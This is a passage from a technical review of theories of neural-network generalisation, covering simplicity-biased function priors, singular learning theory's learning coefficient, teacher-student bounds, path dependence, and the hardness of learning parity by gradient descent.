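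Only one function answers 0 to every input, so it gets a full 1/128 of the probability. The seven perceptron functions that answer 1 to exactly one input share another 1/128, and the many more that answer 1 to exactly 64 inputs also share 1/128. The perceptron therefore favours lopsided functions, which give almost all inputs the same answer. The group also proved that in very wide networks this bias grows with each added ReLU layer. But a function can be simple without being lopsided, such as one whose answers alternate between 0 and 1. Among perceptron functions with the same number of 1s, the researchers often measured a further preference for low complexity, but they did not prove it.

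Valle Pérez and colleagues also applied the function prior to memorisation. They estimated the probability that random weights would fit 10,000 training images, then replaced more and more of the labels with random ones. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude, so functions that fit the true labels take up far more of the prior than functions that memorise random ones. If gradient descent samples the fitting weights roughly uniformly, the same probability also limits the expected error on new images:

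−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

P(U) is the probability of fitting the training set, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit on error fails. For a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%, while guessing would give an error of 50%.

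### How strong the bias has to be

Each complex function is improbable, but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^-K(f), the growth in number cancels the fall in probability, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

A weaker penalty on complexity can ruin generalisation. Suppose the target function has a complexity of 20 bits, and the training set contains 64 of the 128 answers. About 2^64 functions with complexities near 128 bits fit those answers by chance. If each has a weight of 2^-128, their combined weight is 2^-64, far less than the target's 2^-20. If the exponent is halved, so that P(f) is proportional to 2^(-K(f)/2), the target is still 2^54 times as probable as any one complex function. But the complex functions now have a combined weight of 2^64 × 2^-64 = 1, while the target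 has 2^-10. The learner will therefore almost certainly end up with a complex function that fits by accident.

The group's early experiments could not test this, because changing the distribution of the weights hardly affects the bias of a ReLU network. The good generalisation might have come from some other property of networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a different activation function, tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, and researchers call the network ordered. When the weights are large, tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network is chaotic. The group used networks with ten layers of 40 units and raised the spread of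 the initial weights, σw, from 1 to 8.

At σw = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as expected if the bias offsets the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. At σw = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but random networks overwhelmingly computed complex ones.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points each, and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the chaotic networks made far more errors than the ordered ones. The chaotic networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the ordered networks most often learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

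Another test excluded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. This cap hardly changed the errors of the ordered networks as long as it was not below the target's complexity, because they rarely found more complex solutions anyway. The errors of the uniform learner grew steadily as the cap rose.

### Predicting trained networks from untrained ones

The spread of the initial weights also determines where gradient descent starts, so these results alone cannot show that the prior is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict, without using gradient descent, how complex the trained networks' functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 times. For each complexity K, they averaged this probability over the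 five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied the result by the prior probability of that complexity.

The predictions reproduced the main features of the results for both kinds of network, three targets and several training set sizes. This is the group's best evidence, because the accuracy term depends only on the data and the prior depends only on the untrained network. However, the method predicts only the complexity of the learned function, not which function the network will learn. The training method was also a variant of gradient descent that the group had adopted in 2018, when ordinary stochastic gradient descent failed to fit the training data on this task.

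The evidence for images is less direct. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs made more errors as σw or the number of layers increased, and their priors shifted towards complex functions. These systems are too large for the accuracy term to be calculated, so the argument relies on their resemblance to the seven-input case.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all. They accept that gradient descent may add useful biases, and suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from these. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, adds that anyone who locates the basic explanation in gradient descent would have to show that other ways of fitting the data lead to solutions that generalise significantly less well.

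Mingard (2025) makes a stronger claim in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that a prior must follow Zipf's law for learning to be efficient. Under this law, the r-th most probable function has probability of about 1/r. If the probabilities fall more slowly than this, some error on new inputs always remains, and if they fall faster, the learner cannot fit many of the possible targets. Zipf's law agrees with the earlier formula, because a function of complexity K comes after roughly 2^K simpler ones, so its rank is about 2^K and its probability is about 2^-K.

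Zipf's law does not determine which functions are most probable. The thesis also analyses a simplified network whose functions correspond to logical formulas of the type "(A and B) or (C and not D)", and finds that functions with short formulas tend to have higher P(f). A very short program can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. But a formula of this type needs 64 separate clauses to express parity of seven inputs, and the networks generalise badly on it. This is consistent with the inequality, which only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can fall far below it. The parity example shows, however, that a network's bias can differ greatly from a bias towards short programs.

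### Networks that prefer complex functions

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found that the preference for simplicity depends on how the network is built. They gave networks of many designs random weights and evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of each function in three ways, including Lempel-Ziv compression and the share of high frequencies when the function is broken down into waves. The three measures agreed closely.

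Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying signals together raised complexity, and making the layers wider had no effect. Teney and colleagues concluded that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, and that popular designs happen to be biased towards a low one.

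They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose adjustable numbers are the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves. Like the polynomials above, it has no redundancy that would give simple functions extra implementations. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless.

An architecture's bias carried over to training. In one task, the network had to add up several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2, for M equal to 10, 7 or 4. A smaller M makes the answer flip more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data in all three versions but generalised only when M was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once their signals were scaled up to favour more complex functions, but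 others failed at every setting.

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the starting point, Teney and colleagues took an architecture biased toward simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one. Training did not lead to a complex solution. This supports the Oxford group's view that the starting function matters less than what most of the surrounding weight settings compute. Most of these experiments used small networks, but an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, behaved similarly, generating repetitive sequences with its standard activation function and more varied ones with tanh or sine.

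In a second paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best bias for each task. They represented the activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the heights of the points to reduce errors on data that the inner loop had not used.

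For classifying images, the search found activation functions very similar to the smooth versions of ReLU that engineers already use, and accuracy hardly improved. When the network had to output the digit in the same images as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activation functions did clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records, the learned activation functions closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, much as one would expect from Sterkenburg's criticism of universal priors.

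A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong thing. In one experiment, networks were trained on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, the simpler clue, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function tuned for photographs made the network rely on them more, but with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

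The paper still describes the simplicity bias as very effective on average, but warns that complexity is only one aspect of a network's bias. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity, so the search for activation functions had improved something that the paper's measure of complexity does not capture.

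## Volume in weight space as description length

A program's share of the prior comes from counting strings of bits. A network's weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many settings to count, and volume has to take the place of number. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1 and all settings are equally likely. Bushnaq picks one setting, w*, and measures how much of weight space behaves like it:

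C(w*, ε) = −log2(fraction of weight space whose outputs match those of w* within ε)

For each input, the network outputs a probability that the label is 1. Two settings match within ε if, for every possible input and both labels, the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities they assign differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the probabilities differ by at most 0.7%. If one setting in 1,024 matches w*, then C is 10 bits. Without the tolerance, C could be infinite, because specifying a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits.

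C takes over the role of a program's description length, since the behaviour of w* has a share of 2^-C of the prior.

### A limit on the total error

Bushnaq's learner starts from a uniform prior over the weights, updates it by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all settings. He proved that over N labelled inputs,

total expected loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + expected loss of w*

for any setting w* and any tolerance ε.

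The proof starts from the learner's total loss, which is −log2 of the probability given to the whole series of labels, averaged over all of weight space. Counting the contribution of every setting that does not match w* as zero can only lower this average. Each remaining setting gives every label at least 2^-ε times the probability that w* gives it, so it gives the whole series of N labels at least 2^-Nε times the probability that w* does. These settings fill 2^-C of the space, so the average is at least 2^-C × 2^-Nε times the probability that w* gives to the series. Taking −log2 shows that the total loss is at most the sum above.

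His bound for programs limited in length, time and memory, described above, has the same form but without the term Nε. Programs are discrete, so two of them can match exactly, but the bound for networks adds a small amount for imprecision on every input. Neither bound assumes anything about where the inputs come from.

Lowering the tolerance ε reduces Nε but raises C. Suppose C is zero at ε = 1 and each halving of ε adds 100 bits. With a million labels, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a total of 664 + 10,000 = 10,664 bits. A tolerance of 0.0001 gives 1,329 + 100 = 1,429 bits, which is close to the lowest possible total. A tolerance of 0.000001 gives 1,993 + 1 = 1,994 bits. More data justify a smaller tolerance, so the bound depends on how fast the matching volume shrinks as ε decreases.

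### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast a closely related volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the fraction of weight space in which the average loss is within ε of its minimum. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the central result. If the loss is an analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), then for small ε

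V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving ε costs λ bits.

At an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction. The weights with loss up to ε then form a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. With d weights, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Classical statistics assumes that minima look like this. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explained in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that classical statistics requires different parameters to give different models. Models that break this rule, including neural networks, are called singular.

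A network with two weights shows the difference. Its single hidden unit turns the input x into a·tanh(bx), and the right answer is always 0. If a is zero, b has no effect on the output, so b is dead code. The same is true of a when b is zero. The loss is roughly proportional to (ab)². If it equals (ab)², the settings with loss up to ε form a cross along the two axes and fill a fraction √ε(1 + ln(1/√ε)) of the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

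Now suppose the right answer is the function that the same network computes when a and b are both 1/2. Both weights matter, and a change in one cannot make up for a change in the other, so this is an ordinary minimum with λ = 1. There is a second minimum where both weights are −1/2. If the loss near each minimum is the squared distance from it, the regions with loss below ε are two discs that together fill a fraction πε/2 of the square.

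| Permitted loss ε | Share for the zero function | In bits | Share for the other function | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 6.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 4.2 | 0.016% | 12.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 7.0 | 0.00016% | 19.3 |

At ε = 0.0001 the odds in favour of the zero function are about 360 to 1, and at ε = 0.000001 they are about 5,000 to 1. The odds between two programs depend only on their difference in length, but in weight space a function with more dead code gains a larger advantage as the tolerance shrinks. Steepness adds the same number of bits at every tolerance. If the two discs were ten times narrower in one direction, the second function would take 3.3 more bits to describe, but λ would still be 1.

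Urdshals and colleagues turned the volume law into a statement about codes. A sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights to limited precision, then the data in a code based on that network's predictions. A setting that occupies more volume gets a shorter codeword, of about −log V(ε) bits. With n data points, a tolerance much finer than 1/n is not worth its cost, so compared with someone who knows the true source, the sender needs only

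λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded amount

of extra length. At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the leading term is (d/2) log n. For a million weights and a million data points, that is about 10 million bits. If dead code reduced λ to 1,000, it would be about 20,000 bits. The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws and that some setting of the weights reproduces their source exactly.

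The researchers also compared the theory with real language models, the Pythia family, at sizes of up to 6.9 billion weights. They estimated the learning coefficient at many points during training. They then compressed the models, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation), and measured how much compression it took to raise the loss by a fixed amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients generally tolerated less compression, and for quantisation the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficients of networks this large, so the agreement is useful evidence that the estimates measure something real, though it is not evidence that networks with small coefficients generalise better.

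### The training distribution and all other inputs

V(ε) and C(w*, ε) both measure volume, but they define a match differently. V(ε) depends on the average loss over the distribution that supplies the training data, while C requires the outputs to agree on every input. Bushnaq gives the example of a network that learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs and then has to classify animals indoors. A weight that affects the outputs only on indoor photographs is dead code under V(ε), but under C it is live code and adds to the description length.

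Any setting that agrees with a perfect w* on every input also agrees with it on average, but the reverse is often false. C is therefore at least as large as −log2 V(ε) at the same tolerance. (One remark in Bushnaq's post reverses this inequality.) The difference is the number of extra bits needed for a guarantee that still holds when the input distribution changes. Excluding inputs known never to occur, such as images above a certain brightness, from the definition of C may give a tighter bound.

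The two tolerances also apply to different quantities. C limits the difference in log probability, which near an ordinary minimum grows in proportion to the distance from it. The average loss grows with the square of the distance, because the positive and negative differences cancel to first order. Halving ε therefore adds about d bits to C but only about d/2 bits to −log2 V(ε). Bushnaq leaves open whether C generally follows a power law like the one for V(ε), and whether the sampling methods used to estimate λ could estimate C in real networks.

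### Which functions have small learning coefficients

Neither bound identifies the functions that fill a large volume. Joar Skalse, who worked with the Oxford group on the function prior, made this the centre of his objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He described a learner with 15 parameters that satisfies the theory's assumptions:

f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

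The training data consist of a single point, f(1) = 1, which the constant function f(x) = 1 fits, as do x, x², x³ and x⁴. The learner prefers x⁴, although most people would consider the constant the simplest. When f(x) = x⁴, the other four coefficients are zero, and each is a product of several parameters. Once one factor in a product is zero, the others are dead code, because changing them doesn't change the function. The constant term is the longest product, with five factors, and the constant function needs it to equal 1, so none of those factors can be dead code.

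Skalse wrote that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, but this is not quite right if one compares the functions over many inputs. Each of the five coefficients then contributes 1/2 to λ, however many parameters are multiplied together to form it, so x⁴ and the constant both have λ = 5/2. They differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The advantage of x⁴ over the constant therefore grows only as the fourth power of log(1/ε). This effect is much weaker than that of a difference in λ, but it still favours x⁴, as Skalse claimed, and his general argument does not depend on its size. The theory implies good predictions relative to whatever prior the architecture contains, but it gives no reason to expect that prior to favour functions that are simple in any other sense.

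Murfet replied that people conflate two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, and he thought singular learning theory came close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He agreed that the theory had not explained this, although it had reduced much of the problem to asking why networks have small learning coefficients on such data. He also warned against treating λ as a kind of Kolmogorov complexity. In his view, λ measures the information needed to refine an almost correct setting within a particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch.

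Another commenter thought the polynomial was a misleading example because its redundancy is the same almost everywhere. Whatever function it computes, doubling θ2 and halving θ3 leaves that function unchanged. Networks have further redundancy that appears only at certain functions. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and the weights control where they meet. If two neighbouring pieces line up, their meeting point can slide along the line without changing the function. A graph with fewer bends therefore leaves more weights free to vary. Skalse accepted that small coefficients probably correlate with simple functions in neural networks, but he thought this fact about the parameter-function map had to be established separately. He argued that once it is established, singular learning theory is no longer needed to explain generalisation.

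Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data, and a network with four hidden units learns from them. Many weight settings let the larger network compute the same function as the smaller one. The spare unit can be switched off in several ways, or it can duplicate another unit, with the output weight split between the two in any proportion. The network would not have this freedom if it needed all four units to fit the data.

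### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a theorem of this kind for networks with many layers. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produces the correct binary labels. The student, a wider network with the same number of layers, learns by guess-and-check, drawing random weights until it fits all the training data. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero.

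Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. The student then has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is larger than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the permitted error on new inputs. Guess-and-check takes at most 1/p draws on average, because by then it will have drawn the teacher's own function. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Among 1/p draws, bad functions that fit by luck become rare once εN is well above ln(1/p). Here ln(1/p) corresponds to C at zero tolerance, in natural logarithms. Unlike Bushnaq's bound, this theorem requires independent draws, but it covers a single random network rather than an average over all settings.

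It remains to show that p is not too small. To copy the teacher, the student needs one unit for each of the teacher's units, with the same weights, and the weights from its other units to these copies must be zero. All other weights, including those leading into the unused units, can take any value. If layer l has d_l units in the student and t_l in the teacher, and both have the same inputs, the number of weights with a prescribed value is at most the sum of t_l·d_(l−1) + t_l over all layers. Each prescribed weight multiplies p by 1/Q.

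A student with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output has about 1.1 million weights. If a teacher with 10 units in each hidden layer can produce the labels, only 12,021 of the student's weights need prescribed values. With 16 possible values per weight, a permitted error of 10% and δ = 1%, about 330,000 examples are enough. A standard bound that counts all the student's weights would require about 31 million.

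Many practical networks also multiply each unit's input by an adjustable scale. Setting the scale and the unit's offset to zero switches the whole unit off, which leaves more dead code. In the example, the number of prescribed values falls to 5,112, and about 140,000 examples are enough. The number of extra examples needed for a wider student then grows only in proportion to its width.

The teacher's function has this advantage because so many settings of the weights compute it, which makes a random draw more likely to find it. This is the padding argument again. Each individual setting has the same prior probability, so a learner that looked for the single most probable setting would not favor the teacher's function.

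The theorem is useful only if a narrow teacher exists. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers calculated how narrow the teacher would have to be to explain the test errors of two standard networks. The bound would account for ResNet18's error of 30% if a teacher one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights, could produce the labels. For ResNet50's error of 25%, the teacher would need to be one twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 weights. Nobody has found such teachers, but small networks are difficult to train directly, so this does not prove that none exist.

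The team's version of the bound for continuous weights applies only to networks with one hidden layer. It requires the training inputs to keep a minimum angle from the boundaries at which the teacher's units switch. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, this angle was so small that the bound was no better than the one for weights with Q values.

The theorem also shows that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the share with an error above ε falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. A training method that generalises badly under these conditions would therefore need a strong bias towards an exponentially small part of the solutions. The theorem does not rule out such a bias in gradient descent, because it covers only random draws.

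### Two conjectures about networks and programs

A function that a narrow network can compute is simple in one sense, but it need not have a short program, and a function with a short program may need a very large network. Bushnaq stated two conjectures connecting these kinds of simplicity. The first is that a learner that averages over programs on a bounded universal machine predicts about as well as any setting w* of a network's weights, with an extra loss of at most C(w*, ε), plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus small terms for rounding. The second is that a learner that averages over a network's weights predicts about as well as any program within the machine's limits, with an extra loss of at most the program's description length, plus a term for building the machine out of weights, plus Nε.

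If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing the programming language. Bushnaq has proved neither, but he expects something like the first to hold, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision. He thinks the second is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because not every architecture can simulate a universal machine.

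The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate one, such as recurrent networks, which take their own output as input, or transformers (the design behind current language models) that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers of this kind but had trouble with dead code. Unused bits on a program tape are harmless whatever their values, but it is hard to design a network in which unused weights never interfere with the computation. His constructions multiplied the program's description length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would need 2,000 bits. He does not know whether a better construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

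## The view that the path of training decides

Volume determines how often randomly drawn weights implement a function, but gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which depends only on what lowers the loss from the current weights. If no sequence of such steps leads to a simple function, training will miss it, however many weight settings implement it. Some researchers therefore think that volume and description length are poor guides to what training finds, and that predicting it requires knowing which solutions a network can build up piece by piece.

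### Solutions made of useful parts

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research from summer 2023, compares gradient descent to a greedy search. Once a network has part of a solution that lowers the loss, refining that part is easier than starting again with a different solution, even a simpler one.

Suppose one algorithm has two parts, each of which depends on 10 yes-or-no choices and lowers the loss on its own. A rival algorithm depends on 15 choices and lowers the loss only when all of them are right. The rival is five bits shorter, so the universal prior gives it 32 times the weight. But trial and error finds each 10-choice part in at most 1,024 tries, or 2,048 for both, while the rival can take up to 32,768. A search that keeps whatever lowers the loss will usually find the longer algorithm first.

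The write-up predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will learn both. To test this, the researchers made images that combined a handwritten digit with one of a set of patterns, so that either the digit or the pattern was enough to give the label. The network learned to read both at similar rates. However, the second clue was still useful for reducing the loss. If each clue alone settled 90% of the images and left a guess among ten labels for the rest, its average loss would be 0.23. If the hard cases were independent, both clues would fail on only 1% of images, and the loss would fall to 0.023. A learner that sampled weights by volume could also end up with both clues, because together they fit the data better. The result agrees with the low-hanging fruit argument but doesn't rule out the volume hypothesis, the claim that solutions that generalise fill more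 of the space of weights that fit the data.

In another experiment, a network learned to add two whole numbers and take the remainder after division by a fixed number. It formed several circuits (parts of a network that each carry out a subtask), and each gave some information about the answer. The circuits appeared one after another, as the argument predicts, but they often formed in pairs or triples at almost the same moment. A purely greedy search would find them at independent times, so such coincidences would be rare. The researchers accepted that this complicates their account.

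### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Suppose feature A makes feature C easy to learn, feature B does the same for feature D, and a network cannot have both C and D. Whether the network learns A or B first then determines whether it ends up with C or D, and a small change to the training procedure can reverse the result. Counting the implementations of C and D would not predict which one appears. If a later feature E always replaces whichever one the network learned, every run ends with E and path dependence is low.

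Comments on the post gave evidence for both low and high path dependence. Induction heads, which help language models continue repeated sequences, form suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. This suggests low path dependence. Reinforcement learning often gives quite different results when only the random seed changes. One commenter concluded that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not.

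Low path dependence does not show that training follows volume. All runs may reach the same solution because they take the same easy route, even if another solution has more implementations.

### Parity on a hidden subset

One counterexample to using description length as a guide is a function with a very short program that gradient descent struggles to find. The input is a string of 40 random bits, and the label shows whether three of those bits contain an odd number of 1s, but the learner does not know which three. There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 bits out of 40, so naming the right ones takes about 13 bits. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so a learner that checks every subset will almost certainly have only the right one left after 25 examples.

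A partly correct guess doesn't help such a learner find the true subset. If the true subset is bits 1, 2 and 3, a guess of bits 1, 2 and 4 gives the right label only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, and a guess of just bits 1 and 2 is right only when bit 3 is 0. Each happens half the time, so neither guess does better than a coin flip. *The subset parity learning problem* describes this as a lack of incremental pathways and connects it with the low-hanging fruit argument.

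A gradient is an average over examples. Theorists study what can be learned from such averages by analyzing statistical query algorithms, which request the average of a chosen quantity over the data and receive it with some error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why parity is hard for these algorithms. Parities of different subsets of bits are uncorrelated, so a single bounded quantity cannot correlate noticeably with many of them. With an error of 0.1, one query can test at most about 100 subsets. The algorithm therefore needs about 100 queries to find a subset of three bits out of 40, but about 11 billion if the subset can have any size, since there are then 2^40 possibilities. In general, the algorithm must make exponentially many queries or get answers with exponentially small errors.

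Gaussian elimination solves the problem easily. Each example gives a linear equation for the unknown subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Eighty examples are almost always enough to find any subset of 40 bits, and the time needed grows with the cube of the number of bits. This method fails if some labels are wrong. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), every known algorithm for noisy parity on k out of n bits takes time roughly equal to n raised to a power proportional to k. With noisy labels, then, no known algorithm avoids the difficulty that gradient descent faces.

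### What happens when networks train on parity

Networks do learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

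Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that this is not a random search that eventually gets lucky, though it looks like one. Some runs of a random search would succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on the order of the random examples.

Progress during the plateau comes from a faint signal in the gradient. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the k relevant bits. The gradient for an input weight depends on the label multiplied by that input. Multiplying by a relevant input cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant one gives a product of k + 1 bits. For an even k and equal starting weights, a hidden unit's activity correlates slightly more with the shorter product, so the relevant weights receive slightly larger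 gradients. With n input bits, the difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), or roughly 1/260 for four relevant bits out of 41, so training has to average over many examples to detect it.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary networks can learn a parity of k out of d bits from about d^(k−1) examples when k is fixed. For three bits out of 40, that is about 1,600 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a search through all subsets needs 25. The gap widens quickly as k grows, but it narrows if the learner is given part of the answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit of the answer turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two, which takes about 40 examples by the same formula. The program to be learned is as short as before, but its first step is now easier.

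The lower bounds for statistical queries show that for each algorithm, some parity is hard. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that such worst-case results are compatible with most functions being easy to learn. The bounds also don't explain why one particular parity should be hard, since a learner could in principle know that one in advance. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, answered much of this question for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They proved that gradient descent with added noise fails on any fixed parity of sufficiently many bits. Unless the number of steps or the size of the network grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, the trained network does hardly better than one that always outputs zero, even though a network with one more hidden unit than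 there are relevant bits can compute the parity exactly.

The starting weights also matter. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe and colleagues proved that training can learn parities of almost all the bits from certain starting weights. The result still holds when those weights have a small random spread, of order 1/d for d input bits, but a large enough constant spread prevents learning.

The claim in *The subset parity learning problem* that no architecture of reasonable size can learn parity by gradient descent is too strong. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that it holds for gradient descent with some noise when each step averages over a large enough batch. If each step uses a single example, one can choose a network and starting weights, without knowing the hidden subset, that make training imitate any efficient learning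 algorithm, including the one that learns parity by solving linear equations. However, this construction is highly artificial, and nothing suggests that ordinary networks happen to implement it.

The search method can greatly affect what a learner finds from the same data. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked a pretrained language model to propose programs, ran each one, and kept the program with the fewest errors on examples set aside for checking. From 200 labelled examples, this often recovered the exact rule for tasks such as variants of parity and testing whether a number is prime. Transformers trained by gradient descent on the same tasks could fit the examples but did not generalise reliably. The comparison was uneven because the language model had already been trained on code, but its success shows that the examples contained enough information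 to identify the short program.

### Short programs that look random

A pseudorandom function is a short, fast program with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient method can tell its outputs from coin flips, so no efficient learner can learn to predict them, even though the program is short. Cryptographers rely on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

Suppose the program takes 1,000 bits and the key 128. A predictor based on the universal prior would make at most about 1,128 errors and then predict every output correctly. A learner with a feasible running time would not do noticeably better than chance, because its success would then distinguish the outputs from coin flips. This limit applies to gradient descent with any architecture and any starting weights that do not already contain the key, so the construction by Abbe and Sandon does not avoid it.

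An engineer who knew a pseudorandom function's key could set a network's weights by hand to compute the function. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that guess-and-check on a somewhat larger network would then generalise after a moderate number of examples, though it would need an astronomical number of random draws of the weights. If gradient descent always sampled efficiently from the weights that fit the data, it would find the function too, and the cryptography would fail. So if pseudorandom functions exist, gradient descent cannot be an efficient sampler for every dataset. The speed prior does not remove the problem, because these programs run quickly but take a long time to find.

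### Wide and deep matrix factorisations

Random draws generalise from few examples on parity and pseudorandom functions, while gradient descent does not. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that gradient descent can also generalise where random draws do not.

In their setting, the learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix, or table of numbers, from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The hidden matrix has low rank, which makes it simple. In a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row, so 9 numbers determine all 25 entries. With 15 measurements, infinitely many matrices fit. They differ in the 10 unmeasured directions, and the learner generalises if it gets those right.

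The learner represents its answer as a product of several weight matrices, which is a very simple neural network. The number of matrices is the network's depth, and their inner dimension is its width. The network may also apply an activation function between the matrices. Guess-and-check stops once the product fits the measurements within a fixed error.

The theorem on width covers activation functions for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, such as tanh or no activation at all. As the width grows at a fixed depth, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, its advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. This happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, so in the limit the entries become independent normal variables,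 and the measured directions give no information about the others. Many solutions still fit the data, but the prior no longer favors those of low rank.

An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent succeeds in part of this setting. It applies to two matrices with no activation function, very small starting weights, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Together, the theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that gradient descent can generalise where guess-and-check fails. The comparison is imperfect because the starting weights for gradient descent must shrink rapidly as the width grows, while the theorem on guess-and-check keeps their basic spread fixed.

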